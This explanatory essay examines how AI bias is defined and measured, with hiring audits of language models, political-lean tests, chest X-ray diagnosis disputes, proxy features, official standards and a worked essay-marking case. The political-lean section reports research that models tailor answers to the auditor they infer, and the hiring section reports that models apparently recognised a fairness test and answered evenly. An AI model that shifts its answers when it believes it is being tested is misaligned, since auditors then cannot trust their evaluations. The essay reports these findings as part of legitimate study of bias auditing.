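The researchers' second experiment used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the predictions for them were not the most accurate, so group size can't be the whole explanation. A third experiment predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The average squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. The researchers estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

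When outcome noise differs between groups, even the best possible model makes larger errors for one of them. Developers can then equalize the errors only by recording new facts or by making the other group's predictions worse. It is often hard to tell whether a model has reached this limit. Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples, but they need further assumptions to separate bias from outcome noise.

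*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) later applied the same split to learning from partly labeled data, and *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applied it to image classification. The second paper describes outcome noise as disagreement over the correct label. If people label pictures of one group less consistently, better labels may help more than a better model.

### Is unequal scatter bias?

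Waters and Honenberger count unequal accuracy among the broken symmetries they call biases. A program that grades group A's essays to within two points and group B's to within ten treats the groups differently, and the difference will recur with new essays. Members of group B can reasonably complain that their grades are less reliable.

Zhai and Krajcik would have to say that the scores are not biased against B, since their definition requires a tendency to err in one direction. Their answer has a practical advantage, because an obvious remedy for bias against B is to add points to B's scores. That would make B's scores too high on average and leave the scatter unchanged.

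Unequal scatter in scores can still make decisions lean one way. Suppose a company interviews everyone who scores at least 50, and the program's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points for group A and 10 for group B. An applicant who deserves 60 will wrongly miss an interview 2.3% of the time in A and 15.9% of the time in B. An applicant who deserves 40 will wrongly get one at the same rates. The program will therefore invite too few people from B if most applicants deserve 60, and too many if most deserve 40.

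I would therefore not call the scores biased against B, but I would call the decisions biased if the scatter led to more wrongful rejections of qualified people from B. The strongest reason to distinguish the two is that they have different remedies. More accurate scores for B would solve both problems, while a lower cutoff for B would reduce wrongful rejections but admit more unqualified people.

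### Résumés that differ only in a name

When the standard is equal treatment, researchers can test whether a program leans one way by changing one feature of a fictional application and keeping the rest the same. The direction of any difference in the results shows which applicants the program favors.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call applicants for an interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. As in the test of order bias, only the pairs in which a model made different decisions show which way it leans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, slightly more than the gap of 1.6 percentage points in a large experiment with human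 employers.

The 13 later models either favored Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points, or showed no significant gap. Most of them also favored women, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models reversed the direction, but they didn't test this. Also, a single model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023.

Other studies find bias in different directions, partly because they measure different things. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarizes an experiment by An and colleagues in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. Comparing scores by race alone would average these effects and might show almost no difference. The paper also describes a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which white-associated names were favored in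 85% of comparisons. That study tested systems that retrieve résumés by converting text into numbers, and these may behave differently from a chatbot that makes a hiring decision.

Even a single model can favor a group in one decision and disfavor it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire women as otherwise identical men, yet recommended paying the women less, by about 11 cents on the dollar for some models. Calling these models only "biased for women" or only "biased against women" would be incomplete. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording of the task and of the job description may also affect which way a model leans.

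Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether question format explains the disagreement. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models rating, ranking and yes-or-no questions about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

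Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. For hiring, the researchers could rule out a racial penalty as large as the one in the earlier study, but they could not do so for rankings in lending or triage.

Their results also show how easily a comparison can fail to hold everything else fixed. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part of the test were attached to weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the gap to about 0.01. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so even a perfectly matched pair may differ in more than one respect.

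The models also seemed to detect the purpose of the test. When asked, they usually called it a test of fairness, and they gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in name. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show a hidden racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that also differed in quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level.

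### Political lean

Political questions often lack an agreed answer too. Researchers have commonly given models questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with statements, and found that the answers lean left. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) objects that these tests don't allow a balanced answer. Its 84 open-ended prompts produced neutral responses that covered several perspectives, so the lean may depend on forcing the model to choose.

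A questionnaire can also lean one way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the Political Compass Test, so someone who tended to agree with everything would score to the right. Models still score to the left, which strengthens the evidence that their answers to this test lean left. But the paper argues that models also tailor their answers to the kind of person they think is testing them, so the same model might answer a different questioner differently.

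In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests that use requests closer to ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
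- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors (lower is better). Strongly worded liberal questions reduced objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. The score would rise whether the model amplified a liberal user's view or dismissed it, so this difference alone doesn't show a lean to the left. Amplification is more likely, since OpenAI found that it was one of the most common faults and that dismissing users was rare.

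Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. A grader checks whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

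These scores measure unequal treatment but not which side benefits. If Llama's score means 34% of the pairs were uneven, those roughly 459 pairs could have split evenly between the parties or all favored one. A high score doesn't rule out a lean. With a score of 95%, about 68 pairs would be uneven, and a split of 51 to 17 would give a z-score above 4.

The grader's judgment also matters, particularly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results, including its own. Its even-handedness ratings matched GPT-5's for 92% of the pairs checked, while human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

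*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a grader that scores the size of the difference in each pair from 0 to 2 and marks whether it favors the left, the right or neither. A tester can then count how many pairs favor each side, as with the judge that preferred whichever answer came first.

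## Whose bias is it: the system's, the data's or the user's?

Even when an error meets all three criteria, people can disagree about what is biased. Suppose a company uses recordings of London children to train a program that scores reading aloud, and a school in Glasgow buys it. The program scores London children accurately but consistently gives Glaswegian children lower marks than their teachers do. The company could blame the school for using the program on an accent it wasn't made for, the school could blame the company for selling it, and both could blame the recordings.

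### Bias as the user's mistake

Zhai and Krajcik accept that poor design, skewed training data, confounded models or limited computing capacity can make AI biased. But they argue that people should not attribute a bias to the AI if users caused it by giving the AI unfamiliar inputs, misreading its outputs or expecting too much of it. They worry that false accusations spread fear of AI, and that the groups who already benefit least from new technology will lose the most.

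Zhai and Krajcik take one example from Cheuk's 2021 work on machine learning in science assessments. Someone of Chinese heritage asks an AI trained in English "Have you eaten?" in Chinese. The phrase is a greeting, much like "How are you?", but Cheuk suspected that the computer would take it literally and answer that it hadn't eaten. Zhai and Krajcik reply that users are responsible for knowing which language the system was trained in. But they describe a different case, in which a person asks in English and expects an answer that follows Chinese custom. That would be odd to expect, but Cheuk's speaker asked in Chinese, where the phrase is a greeting.

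Their reply is also less convincing for assessments than for chatbots. Someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot can rephrase the question. A pupil whose written answers go to a scoring program usually didn't choose the program and can't correct it. Both the school and the pupil are "users", but only the school could have avoided the mismatch.

Another of their examples is Beauty.AI, a beauty contest judged by a computer, in which nearly all of the 44 winners were white. Zhai and Krajcik argue that people disagree about beauty, so nobody should expect an AI to satisfy everyone. They add that Beauty.AI had learned from examples labeled by humans, and they place the bias in its developers. (Their sentence reads "The bias does rest in the AI algorithms", but the context shows that a "not" is missing.)

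Zhai and Krajcik could have made a better objection, one they do make about Amazon's recruiting tool. The winners' races prove little unless we know how many people of each race entered. If the program did favor white contestants, learning to do so from people explains the preference but doesn't remove it. Zhai and Krajcik also say that we should treat the AI here as the equal of a human individual, and most people would call a human judge who favored white contestants biased, wherever the judge had picked up the preference. They themselves list skewed training data as a genuine cause of AI bias.

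### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three sources

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases in computer systems by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build the system. Technical bias comes from technical limits and design choices, such as ranking planes waiting for take-off alphabetically by airline. Emergent bias arises when people use a finished system in a setting that doesn't suit its design. For example, a bank might install a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighborhood where most people can't read.

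They count all three as biases of the computer system. Beauty.AI's lean would probably be a preexisting bias. The misunderstood greeting would be an emergent bias if such mistakes systematically put Chinese speakers at an unfair disadvantage, and so would the Glaswegian children's low marks. Most later writers also treat the way a system is used as a possible source of bias. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine ways of categorizing AI bias and found broad agreement that it can enter through the data, the development of the model or its implementation.

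Both sides can accept that the Glaswegian children's marks are too low and that the cause is a mismatch between the recordings and the children. They disagree about who should answer for it. Zhai and Krajcik treat "AI bias" as an accusation, and don't apply it when people could have avoided the error by using the system properly. Friedman and Nissenbaum apply the term to the system in its setting and expect designers to anticipate the settings in which people will probably use it.

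This affects the remedy. Zhai and Krajcik recommend certifying professional users, writing better guidance and monitoring systems for bias. Guidance might stop the school from buying the program, but a program for Glaswegian children needs to be trained on Glaswegian recordings. Responsibility also depends on what the company said. The fault is mainly the company's if it advertised the program for all British children, but mainly the school's if it ignored the company's warning against using the program in Scotland. The children's marks are equally wrong in both cases, and a parent who heard the bias called "pseudo" might think they were right, which is a good reason to avoid the word.

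Zhai and Krajcik sometimes go further and say that biases reflect the errors of the humans who create algorithms and train machines. This would excuse every AI system, because people make all of them.

### Chest X-rays and the missing explanation

One of Zhai and Krajcik's examples of pseudo AI bias comes from medicine. They write that for diseases such as pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, algorithms did better on men no matter how researchers tried to improve the training set. They say this is because women's breasts hide the relevant organs on X-rays, so a doctor unaware of this limitation could produce pseudo AI bias.

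In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, keeping the number of cases of each disease equal for men and women. They then measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

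Models trained only on images of men did worse on women than models trained only on images of women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than when each supplied half. Balanced training data worked about as well for each sex as data from that sex alone. Larrazabal and colleagues therefore recommended diverse training data. They did not offer the explanation about breasts.

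*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) found that models diagnosed pneumothorax better in men at every mix of male and female training data tested, but only on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On CheXpert, another large collection, the pattern reversed. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image, to remove the breasts, did not close the gap. When the researchers trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images. Anatomy is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since it should have a similar effect in both collections.

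Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a more likely explanation. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. When there was a drain, the models were more confident that the patient had pneumothorax, whether or not the patient did. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had drains. A model that detects 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without one, regardless of sex, would therefore detect about 75% of the men's cases and 73% of the women's.

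In CheXpert, drains were about equally common among men and women with pneumothorax. Among patients without it, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had drains, so a model that relies on drains will raise more false alarms about men. This may be why the pattern reversed. When Olesen and colleagues tested models on CheXpert images in which drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer significant. The images the models handled well and badly also differed in other illnesses, so drains may not explain everything.

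This case doesn't fit the label "pseudo AI bias" well. The models had learned a shortcut from their training data, which by Zhai and Krajcik's account can be a genuine source of AI bias. The shortcut is also a problem for both sexes, because a drain usually means a doctor has already found the disease.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports on models trained on three public collections with about 707,000 X-rays in total. The study measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients a model labels healthy. In the collection from Boston, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. In the NIH collection, it was more common among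 men and patients over 80, though the test included very few people that old.

The researchers define bias as a difference in performance for or against a group, so they can call a difference bias without knowing its cause. They did check the direction of the errors. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (healthy patients labeled ill). Random errors would have increased both rates, so this pattern suggests that the models tended to label these patients healthy.

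Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between groups in the data could produce this pattern. In CheXpert, for example, 9% of Black women over 40 had no recorded disease, compared with 21% of those under 40. The researchers had used a single threshold for everyone.

For example, suppose that at every age, 10% of patients with clear X-rays and 80% of patients with shadows on their X-rays are ill. A program labels every clear image healthy and every shadowed image ill.

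| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 200 | 500 |
| Shadowed images | 800 | 500 |
| Ill patients with clear images | 20 | 50 |
| Ill patients with shadowed images | 640 | 400 |
| Underdiagnosis: share of ill patients labeled healthy | 3% | 11% |
| Overdiagnosis: share of healthy patients labeled ill | 47% | 18% |

The program treats identical images identically, yet it underdiagnoses younger patients more and overdiagnoses them less. An ill younger patient is almost four times as likely to be sent home as an ill older one. That gap matters whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for differences in age or disease by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already noted that separate thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups, and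 that the number needed multiplies with every characteristic developers take into account.

Wrong labels are harder to correct. Suppose doctors missed a disease in some Black patients and recorded them as healthy. As with arrest records, testing on more data from the same source can't reveal the mistake, and Bernhardt and colleagues say the only good remedy may be to label the images again. They add that a model that spotted the missed disease would look wrong. But it would appear to overdiagnose Black patients, the opposite of the published pattern. Missed diagnoses in the records are therefore more likely to have hidden some underdiagnosis than to have made it appear where there was none.

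Bernhardt and colleagues claim only that this experiment couldn't separate bias in the models from bias in the data. They don't claim that the models were fair. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues made a related criticism in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply, and the dispute continued. Some later analyses found that the gaps tended to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

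Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model trained on X-rays and doctors' reports against three radiologists, using 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labeled. The model was about as accurate as the three radiologists or better on the three highlighted conditions, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. This partly answers the objection that one group's images may simply be harder to read, because the radiologists should then have had similar gaps.

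The result is less certain than Yang and colleagues' p-values imply. Some are as small as 10^−206, which 666 images could hardly justify. The researchers probably treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the images as independent evidence.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model and the disease. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tested a pneumonia model on equal numbers of men and women with and without the disease. It gave false alarms for 73 of 250 healthy women and 55 of 250 healthy men, but detected pneumonia about equally often in both sexes. After an attempt to make the model fairer, false alarms changed to 69 for women and 63 for men. Detected cases rose from 205 to 215 in men, but only from 200 to 201 in women. The new gap in detection could be due to chance, but a developer who checked only false alarms would have missed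 it.

### Proxies and intent

Developers often try to prevent bias by removing race or sex from a program's inputs. This may not work, because features that seem harmless can stand in for group membership. Johnson calls this the proxy problem.

Suppose an employer's past ratings average 70 for men and 60 for women who did equally good work. A program learns to predict the ratings from data that omits gender but includes who plays netball, which 40% of the women and 5% of the men do. If there are equal numbers of men and women, eight in nine netball players are women. The players' ratings therefore average about 61 and everyone else's about 66. If the program predicts these averages, its predictions will average about 64 for women and 66 for men. The gap has shrunk from ten points to about two, but adding other data that correlates with gender could restore more of it. Men who play netball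 will also have predicted ratings about five points lower than other men's.

Deleting netball would be easy, but a feature such as years of experience is harder to handle because it may be a clue to gender and also help to predict performance. Medical images may not even have a separate feature to delete. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that models could identify race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, even among patients with similar body-mass indexes. Predictions from body-mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

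A model that can identify a patient's race doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis. But Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports research suggesting that models do use traits like race and sex as shortcuts. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the problem to how the images are taken, and reports that reducing the influence of these factors also reduces underdiagnosis bias.

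Proxies are one reason not to make intent part of the definition of bias. The netball program penalizes women although nobody designed it to. Zhai and Krajcik's phrase "purposely distorted" would exclude this case, but their three criteria would not. They also accept skewed training data as a cause of AI bias without asking whether anyone skewed it on purpose. Johnson adds that people are often unaware of their own biases, so asking them about their intentions is a poor test.

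Intent still matters for blame and can help predict what happens next. Suppose two lenders reject the same applicants by ZIP code, one to exclude an ethnic group and the other because ZIP codes predicted repayment. If a regulator bans the use of ZIP codes, the first lender is more likely to look for another proxy for ethnicity. Knowledge matters too, because a company that discovers a bias in its program and keeps selling the program unchanged is more to blame than it was before, even if it never wanted the bias.

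### Finding the source

To find the source of a gap, a tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the gap shrinks.

| What the tester changes | What a smaller gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The share of each group in the training data, with the total fixed | The model had too few examples of one group |
| The hospital or other source of the test data | The original patients, equipment or labels contributed |
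| The labels, by asking independent experts to label a sample again | The records were wrong more often for one group |
| The mix of ages and diseases, by comparing similar patients | The groups differed in ways that affect diagnosis |
| A suspected clue, by removing it or making it equally common in each group | The model used a shortcut or proxy |
| The conditions of use, by following the maker's instructions | The system did not suit the way people were using it |

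New labels are only useful if they don't repeat the old mistakes. Arias-Duart and colleagues recommend having more than one professional label clinical data, and checking whether the equipment used to collect the data matches the equipment at the sites where the model will be used.

Any one of several changes may be enough to remove a gap. In the pneumothorax case, the gap arose because drains were more common in one sex and the models relied on them. It would disappear if drains were equally common in both sexes, or if the models ignored them. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gap is due to the data and what percentage to the model.

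Experiments also can't determine who should pay for the repair. In the Glasgow school's case, that depends on what the company said the program could do, whether it had tested the program on Scottish accents, and what the school knew when it bought the program.

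## One case judged from start to finish

Suppose a school uses an AI program to mark essays from 0.0 to 10.0. A student in group B, the students who immigrated as children, gets 4.0. A teacher thinks the essay deserves 7.0, and the student complains that the program is biased against immigrants. The case is invented, but a school could investigate a real complaint the same way.

One mark that is 3 points too low is a deviation, but it can't show a pattern. Testers therefore compare the program's marks with human marks for 400 essays from each group, one essay per student. They leave out the essay in the complaint because they know about it only because its mark was low. On average, the program marks group A's essays 0.02 points too low and group B's 0.22 points too low. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group.

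standard error of each average = 0.8/√400 = 0.04

standard error of the gap = √(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057

z = (0.22 − 0.02)/0.057 ≈ 3.5

If the program treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,500 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.09 to 0.31 points. A's average error is half a standard error from zero, so there is no good evidence that the program marks A too low.

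### Checking the human marks

These figures assume that the human marks are right. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international vocabulary for AI, "ground truth" need not match the real-world value. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, give the example of junior lawyers sorting documents that are almost all irrelevant to a case. The lawyers tend to label a few as relevant anyway, because finding nothing would feel like not doing the job. Teachers who expect immigrants to make more mistakes might similarly find faults that aren't there.

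The school asks experts to mark all 800 essays again without seeing the students' names or the earlier marks. They find that the human marks for A were right on average, but those for B were 0.10 too low. The program's error for B is therefore larger than it first seemed:

(program − human mark) + (human mark − expert mark) = −0.22 − 0.10 = −0.32

The gap between the groups grows to 0.30. If the teachers had instead marked B 0.20 too high, the program's error for B would have been −0.02, the same as for A, and the apparent bias would have disappeared.

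Re-marking a small sample might not have been enough. If the differences between the teachers' and experts' marks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 0.10 gap between groups would have a standard error of 0.07 with 100 essays from each, and could easily be due to chance. With 400 from each group, the standard error would be 0.035.

### Reruns and the cause

The program may give the same essay a different mark each time, so the testers have it mark all 800 essays ten times. Repeated marks for one essay have a standard deviation of 0.3. This scatter accounts for 14% of the total variance (0.09 of 0.64). It would typically move the gap in a single run by only about 0.02. The average gap over the ten runs is still 0.30.

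Averaging the runs reduces the standard error of the gap only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.053, because most of the error comes from particular essays and recurs in every run.

The testers then read the B essays with the largest errors and notice that many state their main claim in the last paragraph, as some schools abroad teach. The school's marking instructions have no rule about where the claim should go. To test whether its position affects the program's marks, the testers take 200 new essays from both groups that state the claim in the last paragraph and move it to the first. The program's marks rise by 0.4 on average, while the experts' marks stay the same. Without the experts' marks, the testers couldn't rule out that the change had improved the essays.

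In the original sample, 70% of B essays and 10% of A essays put the claim last. The penalty therefore lowers B's average by 0.28 and A's by 0.04, which explains 0.24 of the 0.30 gap. The remaining 0.06 is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

Knowing the cause also helps the school avoid a bad fix. Adding 0.32 to every B mark would make B's average correct. But B students who put their claim first would then get marks about 0.28 too high, and A students who put it last would still lose 0.4. Emory and Grossman warn that such adjustments can hide a bias without removing it.

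### The complaint itself

The school should correct the student's mark whatever the comparison between groups shows. *AI bias* (Poama and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely on automated outputs instead of looking carefully for other evidence. A school that refused to re-mark the essay because the program is accurate on average would be making this mistake.

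The gap between the groups explains little of the 3-point error. A small loss on many B essays fits the data better than a large loss on a few. If the program took 3 points from one B essay in ten and nothing from the rest, the average loss would also be 0.30, and the gap could explain more of the error. But losses that uneven would by themselves give B's errors a standard deviation of 0.9, and the testers found 0.8.

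If the errors follow a normal distribution, the program marks about one B essay in 2,500 at least 3 points too low, compared with one A essay in 10,000. B students are then four times as likely to suffer such an error. But the normal distribution is often a poor fit for extreme errors, and even an accurate ratio wouldn't show what happened to this student.

The testers run the student's essay ten times and get marks between 3.6 and 4.5. The error is clearly stable across runs, but it may be specific to this file. They then discover that the scanner skipped a page. With the full essay, the program gives 6.6, and moving the main claim to the first paragraph raises the mark to 7.0. The missing page lowered the mark by 2.6 points, and the bias lowered it by 0.4. The student was right that the mark was too low and that the program was biased, but the missing page caused most of the error.

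### Changing one fact at a time

Three variations on the case show how much the verdict depends on the definition. In all of them, the experts' marks are the standard.

| Version | Average error, A | Average error, B | Standard deviation of errors, A | Standard deviation of errors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low marks for B (the original case) | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Low marks for everyone | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
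| Erratic marks for B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Accurate but unequal marks | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Low marks for everyone, like those from the essay program called Strict, affect who passes more than how students rank.

If the marks for B are erratic, about 21% of B essays are mismarked by more than 2 points, compared with 1% of A essays. About 3% of B essays get a mark at least 3 points too low, so the student's complaint would be one of many.

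With accurate but unequal marks, A averages 6.5 and B averages 5.9, and the experts agree with both figures. B's essays are weaker because the city put most immigrant students in schools with too few teachers.

### The official definitions

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021), a technical report, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". ISO/IEC's vocabulary (22989) has the same definition. "Treatment" covers any kind of action, including a prediction or a decision.

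This definition doesn't require a mistake, so under a literal reading, a program that gives good essays higher marks than bad ones is biased. That is consistent with the report, which describes some bias as necessary for AI to work and calls the rest "unwanted bias". The report's preferred terms are "bias" for what goes into a system and "unfairness" for the effects on people. In those terms, the penalty for a late claim is a bias, and the lower marks for B are unfair.

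The report defines statistical bias separately, as a consistent numerical offset from the true value. Its example is a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, an error that does no harm if the car avoids both equally. Low marks for everyone are similarly harmless if the school uses them only to rank students.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 1270, starts from the statistical sense of bias. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) consider this sense too narrow and divide AI bias into statistical, human and systemic (or institutional) kinds.

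Schwartz and colleagues also quote another ISO definition, "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". In the essay case, the reference values are the teachers' marks. By this wording the bias would be the teachers' 0.10, and the program's own error wouldn't count.

Neither organization has replaced these texts. Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) adopts the 2021 report unchanged. An amendment to the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), covers generative AI and is due in March 2027. NIST's catalogue entry for Schwartz and colleagues listed no replacement in May 2026.

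The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines "AI system" and many other terms, but not bias. It still requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. *Standardised bias?* points out that European standards bodies must consider existing international standards when they write the detailed rules, so the ISO wording may still have some influence.

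A draft European standard, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (November 2026), covers bias that the provider and deployer don't want, judged by their own specification of the system. The penalty for a late claim is clearly unwanted if the school specified that marks depend only on content and language. A vague specification would make the student's case harder to prove.

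### Bias in US discrimination law

Schwartz and colleagues describe two kinds of unlawful bias that US courts recognize. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than similar people because of a protected trait, such as race or national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or practice disproportionately harms a protected group. If an employer used the essay program to choose staff, the penalty for a late claim might count as disparate impact, because it applies to everyone but affects immigrants more.

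In 2022, federal courts disagreed about whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. Suppose 400 equally able applicants from each group take the test, and 80% of A and 74% of B pass. The z-score is about 2.0, which is barely significant. But B's pass rate is 93% of A's, above the 80% threshold below which federal guidelines generally treated a group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The same figures might therefore support a claim in one court and not in another.

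Emory and Grossman advise lawyers to separate discriminatory bias from statistical bias and from "positive-tendency" bias, which is a tendency that a system needs to do its job. Autocorrect, for instance, has to favor "the" over "teh". They also say that discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong. Even if Duke Power's records of who held a diploma had been perfectly accurate, its hiring rule would still have been discriminatory.

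### Verdicts on the four versions

The table applies each definition to the program's marks. Several verdicts depend on facts or norms that the definition itself doesn't supply.

| Definition | Low marks for B | Low marks for everyone | Erratic marks for B | Accurate but unequal marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Yes | No | Only if B students unfairly lose opportunities | Only if the marks are an unfair basis for a decision |
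| Kelly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the school owes students equally reliable marks | Only if a genuine norm requires an allowance for schooling |
| Zhai and Krajcik | Yes | Doubtful, since no group gains | No | No |
| ISO/IEC, 22989 and TR 24027 | Yes | Not between groups, but TR 24027 would call it statistical bias | Arguably | Yes, taken literally |
| Schwartz and colleagues, SP 1270 | Yes, statistical | Yes, statistical | Not in the statistical sense | Yes, systemic bias in the schooling |

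Only the original case is bias by every definition, and Zhai and Krajcik might dispute even that one. They could call it pseudo AI bias if nearly all the training essays put the claim first, on the grounds that the school gave the program unfamiliar inputs.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's verdict on low marks for everyone depends on the program marking every student. If teachers marked half the essays accurately and all the students competed for the same prize, the students marked by the program would be at an unfair disadvantage, even though A and B would still be equal.

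Whether erratic marks are biased under the ISO definition is unclear, because it doesn't specify whether less reliable marks are a difference in "treatment". ISO/IEC's report does list worse performance for some people as a kind of unfairness. Accurate but unequal marks are unbiased under the statistical definition but biased under the ISO one, because B's lower average is a systematic difference whether or not the marks are correct.

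### Reporting the finding

A school that announced only that its program was "biased against immigrants" would leave parents unsure which of these situations it had found. It should state the standard, the conditions of the test, and the direction and size of the error. The cause belongs in a separate sentence, because the evidence for it comes from a different experiment. So does the student's complaint, which was mostly about a missing page. The main finding could read:

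Version 2 of the program marked group B's essays in the June exam an average of 0.32 points out of 10 lower than experts who did not know the students' groups. It marked group A's essays 0.02 points lower than the experts did. The gap between the groups was therefore 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.40; 400 essays per group, averaged over ten runs).
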